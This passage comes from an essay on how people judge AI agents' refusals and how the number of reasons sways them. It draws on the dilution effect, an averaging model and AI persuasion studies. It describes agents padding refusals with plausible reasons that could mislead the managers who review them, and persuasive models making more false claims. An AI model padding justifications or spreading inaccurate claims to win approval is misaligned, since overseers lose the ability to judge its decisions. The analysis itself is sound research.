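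If these results apply to AI agents, padding a refusal with extra reasons could be most persuasive to the people who are supposed to catch it. Maya needs the file, so she will read the agent's refusal closely. A manager who skims two hundred refusals has less at stake in each one and may be more impressed by five reasons than by two. The longer list shouldn't impress the manager more, because a fluent agent can list five plausible reasons whether or not its refusal is right.

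Two other findings concern weak additions to a strong case. In 1981 Richard Nisbett and two colleagues described the *dilution effect*: when people predict something from a telling fact, adding irrelevant details makes their predictions less extreme. In 2012 Kimberlee Weaver, Stephen Garcia and Norbert Schwarz described the *presenter's paradox*. People who put together an offer or a penalty tend to include a minor extra because they think it adds to the whole, but people who judge the result tend to average its parts. For example, participants judging penalties saw a $750 fine plus two hours of community service as milder than the fine alone.

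These findings may seem to conflict with the evidence that more arguments persuade, but one simple model of averaging can produce both. Suppose a reader starts from a neutral view, scored 0, and gives it the same weight as each reason. If the reasons have strengths *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the reader's support for the decision is

(0 + *s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) ÷ (*n* + 1).

The table compares this reader with one who only counts reasons and one who adds up their strengths, as a presenter might.

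| Strength of each reason | Reader who counts | Reader who adds | Reader who averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 4.0 |
| 8 and 8 | 2 | 16 | 5.3 |
| 8, 8 and 8 | 3 | 24 | 6.0 |
| 8 and 2 | 2 | 10 | 3.3 |

For the reader who averages, a second strong reason raises support from 4.0 to 5.3, and a weak one lowers it to 3.3. An extra reason helps only if it is stronger than the support the reader already feels. An argument poor enough to provoke objections would have negative strength, and adding more like it would lower support further, as in the 1984 experiment. The reader who counts prefers any two reasons to one.

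Averaging reasons is a mistake when one of them is sufficient. Maya's lack of authorisation justifies the refusal just as fully if the agent adds that her request arrived late in the day. The added reason may make people wonder how the agent decided, but it doesn't give them grounds to doubt that the policy requires the refusal.

To help Maya judge its refusal correctly, an agent should therefore leave out the time of day but mention the personal data, which would still stop her after she got approval. The number of reasons is a poor guide to when to stop adding them. The CFPB's advice that more than four reasons are unlikely to help a loan applicant may be sensible, but these experiments don't establish four or any other number as the limit.

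### Persuasion by volume

Recent experiments with AI suggest that making many claims can persuade people even when they are paying attention. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The models tried to change their minds using one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Giving facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could.

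The researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. But the most persuasive setups were also less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise.

| | Claims per conversation | Share inaccurate | Inaccurate claims per conversation |
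|---|---|---|---|
| Average setup | 5.6 | 16.0% | 0.9 |
| Most persuasive setups | 22.1 | 29.7% | 6.6 |

The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, rather than what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, more of its claims were false, but it was no more persuasive. Asking for more reasons may have a similar side effect. Arunkumar V's small models also cited more irrelevant facts when asked to list every rule behind a denial.

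*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including world-champion debaters. The AI moved opinion 4.1 points further than the debaters did, even after they had practised against it and studied what it would have said in their place. The researchers then made the AI write messages of about 50 words and wait about a minute and a half before each one, as the debaters did. It made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage disappeared.

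That restriction also changed the length and speed of the AI's messages, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims. In a separate analysis, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than either the number of words or the number of accurate claims. People seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from false ones, since their sense that the other party had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

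The researchers suggest three explanations. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a given person, or people may treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. Only the last is the rule of thumb that Petty and Cacioppo's uninvolved readers seemed to use. Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts that opinions based on such cues fade faster than opinions based on careful thought. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's effect therefore lasted at least as well, which doesn't support the idea that people had merely been counting claims.

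These studies measured changes of opinion on questions such as tax and immigration, which have no agreed right answer, whereas a refusal can be right or wrong under a written policy. The studies show that people may be convinced by an agent that makes many claims, but not that they would accept more bad refusals from it. The persuaders were also trying to change people's minds, while a file agent may only be reporting its reasons.

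### What human ratings reward

Developers often train models on people's preferences between answers, so a preference for long justifications could influence what models write. There is some evidence of such a preference. Across all the answers Pasch studied, not only the refusals, answers one standard deviation longer had a win rate about 8 percentage points higher, even after accounting for which model wrote them. Kim and colleagues think people's preference for long answers probably explains why language models give explanations without being asked.

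The 2025 persuasion study comes closest to testing what happens when a developer selects for people's reactions. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 replies at every turn. With openly available models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points, added about one claim per conversation, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The procedure selected for changes of opinion rather than high ratings, and it did not retrain the model that wrote the replies. Still, the result suggests that selecting for people's reactions can produce more claims and make a smaller share of them accurate.

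For refusals, training may instead favor shorter answers. Zheng and colleagues tested six models that score answers, including *reward models*, which developers use to decide which answers to reinforce during training. When the user's motive was malicious, several gave their highest score to a direct refusal, which people disliked. They often gave their lowest score to partial compliance, the kind of refusal people liked best. A developer therefore can't assume that a reward model will score refusals the way users would, or that it will score longer refusals higher.

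A developer could test this by having its reward model score three versions of the same correct refusal. The first would say only that Maya lacks authorisation, the second would add that personal data would leave the company, and the third would add three irrelevant facts. If the third version scored highest, training with that reward model would probably teach the agent to pad its refusals. If the first scored highest, training might teach the agent to leave out the data problem, which would stop Maya again on Wednesday.
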